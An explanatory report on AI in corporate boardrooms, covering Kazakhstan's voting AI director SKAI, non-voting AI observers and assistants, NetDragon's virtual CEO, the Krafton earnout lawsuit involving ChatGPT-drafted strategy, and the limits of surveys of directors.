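A few companies have brought AI into their boardrooms, but there is little sign that investors forced them to. The system with the most formal power has a vote on the board of a Kazakh state fund, and the government that gave it the seat owns the whole fund. Most of the other systems prepare papers or comment on discussions. The best evidence of AI shaping an executive decision comes from a Delaware lawsuit about a chatbot that had no official role.

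### SKAI, the AI director in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna is Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, which holds the state's stakes in oil, mining, railway and energy companies. The government, its only shareholder, added an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights, meant to make the fund's governance more transparent and its decisions better informed. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, which the fund partly owns.

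SKAI attended its first meeting that October. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) records that SKAI reported on the fund's purchases from domestic producers, which had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge in nine months, and predicted that the fund would exceed its purchasing plan for the year. One of the figures SKAI presented for 2024, 414 contracts with 516 producers, looks wrong, and the official account doesn't explain how there could be fewer contracts than producers.

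Ordinary software can report on purchases, but SKAI also "voted on all the items", according to the fund's chief executive, quoted in *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026). The official account doesn't mention any decision that SKAI's vote changed.

SKAI's vote could matter if the human directors disagreed. There were six of them at the first meeting, so SKAI could have broken a three-to-three tie. A seventh joined in April 2026, bringing the board to eight, according to KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026). If all seven people vote, SKAI can now affect the result only by siding with the minority in a four-to-three split. That would produce a tie, and the outcome would depend on the board's rule for ties.

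The other directors can outvote SKAI, and the government can remove it. The prime minister chairs the board. Zhaoyi Li hoped that AI directors would be more independent of managers than human ones, but SKAI depends on people to supply its documents and set up its part in meetings.

Kazakh company law, like Delaware's, requires directors to be human. When an association of minority shareholders raised the appointment, the fund pointed to a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, argues that this law covers only who elects the directors, not who may serve, so directors must still be human. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator has also said the appointment breaches national law.

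Voting by post raises a further difficulty because Kazakh directors may not delegate their duties. If an employee signed a ballot for SKAI, a court might treat that as unlawful delegation. It is also unclear whether SKAI counts towards the minimum number of votes needed for a valid decision. Ospanov recommends that investors who do business with the fund consider asking for a written promise that they will be compensated if a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part.

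The fund kept SKAI but now describes its position more cautiously. Its 2025 notice to the stock exchange called SKAI an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its 2025 report, counts SKAI among the board's eight members but lists only four people as independent directors. A 2026 draft listing document for the state railway, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, calls SKAI "an additional member on a pilot basis".

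The usual shareholder pressure cannot explain the appointment, because the government owns all the fund's shares and cannot legally sell them. No activist could win a proxy contest, and no bidder could take over the fund. National policy is a more likely reason. Kazakhstan aims to become a fully digital state by 2028 and had just opened a ministry of artificial intelligence, according to Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

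The fund also uses the name SKAI for an AI system, including a central data platform, that it is building for its whole group, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*. If directors came to rely on that system for their information, it could influence their decisions more than SKAI's one vote in eight does.

### Observers, assistants and a virtual chief executive

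Other companies have given AI a non-voting role in board meetings. In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, created the post of AI observer for Aiden Insight. The Abu Dhabi technology company G42 developed the system, which follows the discussion, picks out its main themes and offers analysis and recommendations while the directors talk.

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse material before important meetings, and to reduce human bias.

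An earlier case attracted more publicity, making headlines around the world. In August 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese video game company listed in Hong Kong, announced that a "virtual humanoid robot" named Tang Yu would be the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. NetDragon said that Tang Yu would speed up routine work and supply data for decisions. Those tasks sound more like the work of office software than of an executive, so the title is weak evidence that anyone at NetDragon gave up authority.

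| Organisation and system | What the AI may do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Samruk-Kazyna, SKAI | Analyse, recommend and vote | The other directors; the government can also remove it |
| IHC, Aiden Insight | Comment and recommend during meetings | The directors, since an observer has no vote |
| Lloyds, AI agent | Help to plan and prepare for meetings | The directors and executives who use it |
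| NetDragon, Tang Yu | Hold the title of rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | The parent company's human managers |

Directors also use AI without giving it a name or a title. Brian Stafford, who runs the board software company Diligent, told Birchall that one chief executive has AI play an activist investor. At a company that makes many acquisitions, a director asks AI to argue against every deal. Both uses could strengthen human judgment, because directors hear objections that colleagues might be too polite to raise.

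Stafford also expects boards to rely less on outside advisers, since clients are asking for AI specialists in subjects such as the Middle East and sustainability. A Delaware board that replaced outside advisers with AI might save money but lose the legal protection that comes with relying on a human expert.

Another chief executive told Stafford, half-jokingly, "I'd immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI", and wanted to pay half as much for it. The aim was to make the directors nervous. Replacing directors with AI would weaken the board's control over the chief executive, as in Ferreira and Li's model, even if the AI had no authority to make decisions.

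### The Krafton case

In 2021 the South Korean publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the survival game Subnautica, for $500 million. It also agreed to an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later revenue. Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so the full amount would be due if revenue reached about $150 million. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

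According to Vice Chancellor Will (2026) in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Krafton's staff forecast in May 2025 that releasing Subnautica 2 that August would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million, about twice what Krafton thought the studio was worth. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought he had made a bad deal and feared looking like a "pushover". He told a colleague that being a pushover "would even amount to breach of fiduciary duty" for a director.

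Kim's remark is an example of an executive who believed fiduciary duty required more than it did. Directors may bargain hard for their shareholders, but their duty to them does not excuse the company from a contract it has signed.

On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim that dismissing the three leaders for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also said the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He kept asking, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio.

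ChatGPT also wrote a strategy for Krafton to follow if the talks failed. Under this plan, Krafton would present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust, and lock down the studio's publishing rights and access to its code. It would also prepare a legal defence, and combine legal and financial pressure with incentives to settle.

Will found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month. Krafton posted a message to fans on the studio's websites without involving the studio, and took control of the studio's account on Steam, the main online shop for its PC games. On 1 July Krafton dismissed Gill and the founders, saying they intended to release the game too early.

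By the trial Krafton had dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly stepped back from their jobs, and that all three leaders had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will found that Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles. Will considered the downloads wrong, but found that the three had made them to protect the studio's work and not to deceive anyone. Will therefore concluded that Krafton had broken the contract. In March 2026 Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill, though not the founders, and extended the earnout period by 258 days, the length of Gill's absence.

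The two sides settled at the start of July. Krafton did not disclose the terms, according to 문's *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (2026). Holt's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026) reported that Gill left again, and Wilson's *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* reported that the game's developers are to receive much larger bonuses. GamingBolt's *Subnautica 2 Studio CEO Departs Again* puts the payout at more than $250 million, which would mean the plan saved Krafton nothing.

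### What the Krafton ruling decided about AI

The court did not decide whether Kim had breached a fiduciary duty by using ChatGPT. Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of the studio's former shareholders, who complained that Krafton had broken its contract with them. Krafton's own shareholders were not suing, and the business judgment rule was no defence to a contract claim.

Some press coverage made the ruling sound broader than it was. *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Will said executives should use independent human judgment and not leave good-faith decisions to AI. The opinion contains no such passage. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger) concludes that the ruling sets no new legal standard for the use of AI.

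If shareholders of a Delaware company sued its chief executive over a plan like this, the ignored warning would probably matter more than the use of a chatbot, because a reckless human consultant could have proposed the same steps. Their case would be stronger if they could show that the chief executive understood the risk and hid it from the board.

The case is also only partial evidence that real authority passed to AI. ChatGPT supplied much of the plan, and Krafton carried most of it out, but Kim could have stopped at any point. He wanted to avoid the earnout before he consulted ChatGPT, and he did not accept its first answer. When the talks stalled in late June, a colleague, Richard Yoon, wrote that it might be easier to "just do a takeover", and Kim told him to set a date.

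In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal follows an agent who knows more. Kim already had sound advice from Maria Park but used AI to find a way around it. A board that worries about AI taking over decisions should also worry about an executive who can get a detailed plan for a bad decision without persuading any colleague to write it.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, but he had shared the strategy with Yoon, and the opinion quotes it at length. Dhanawade and colleagues warn that an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain conversations with AI, because they may not have the legal privilege that keeps a client's discussions with a lawyer confidential.

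Such records could make disloyalty easier to prove, for example if the retailer's chief executive had asked a chatbot how to hide the results of a pricing trial from the board. They could also help careful directors show that they had questioned the AI's advice before following it.

Krafton owned the whole studio and had the right to choose its directors, but Will barred it from using the studio's board to obstruct Gill's decisions about releasing the game. The contract gave the studio's leaders authority over those decisions and allowed a court to enforce it directly. If the retailer bought a pricing company and promised its managers the same kind of control, a court might stop the retailer from replacing their AI system with human price-setters.

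### What surveys of directors measure

Surveys give a broader picture than individual cases, but companies that sell AI have paid for some of the most striking surveys. Board Intelligence, which makes AI software for boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Birchall reports that 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep making as AI improves.

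Even a random sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the choice of respondents could matter more. If many were customers of Board Intelligence, for example, they would probably be more interested in AI than most directors are. The company also benefits if boards believe their peers are already dealing with the question.

The wording is also broad enough that the 49% would include both a board that reviewed its decisions and chose to leave all of them to people and one that was about to automate its pricing. The result does not show whether an investor, a regulator or the directors themselves prompted the review. It is evidence that boards are thinking about the subject, but it provides little information about pressure or how much authority they have handed over.

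Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2025) came closer to measuring pressure. The Harris Poll surveyed more than 500 chief executives for the report, and 74% said they could lose their jobs within two years if they did not deliver measurable business gains from AI. That suggests strong pressure to use AI, even allowing for Dataiku's interest in the result as a seller of AI software. But chief executives can deliver gains by buying better tools or cutting staff, as Irenic wanted Snap to do, without handing their decisions to AI. The figure also doesn't separate fear of investors from fear of the board or of competitors.

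In the same survey, 94% of chief executives said an AI agent could give advice on business decisions at least as good as a human director's. They have a stake in the comparison, because directors can dismiss them and an AI adviser cannot.

A better way to measure investor pressure would be to ask directors whether any shareholder had asked them in the past year to let AI make a decision that a person was then making and, if so, what the board did. Neither survey's headline results include this information, and the survey by Ransbotham and colleagues that Ferreira and Li cite covers AI use across whole companies, not in boardrooms.

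People who work with many boards have seen little control handed to AI so far. Joanne McEnteggart is an executive at IQ-EQ, a fund-services firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries. She told Birchall that boards mostly use AI to summarise board papers and tidy up minutes. Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but calls this "very uncommon". Both accounts are impressions rather than counts, but they describe what boards do, not what directors fear or expect.

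McEnteggart also said that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. If directors are evenly split over a new warehouse and agree to follow the AI's view, the AI has decided the matter. The minutes might record only the directors' vote, so the AI's role would not show up in a list of AI board members or a survey about formal roles.
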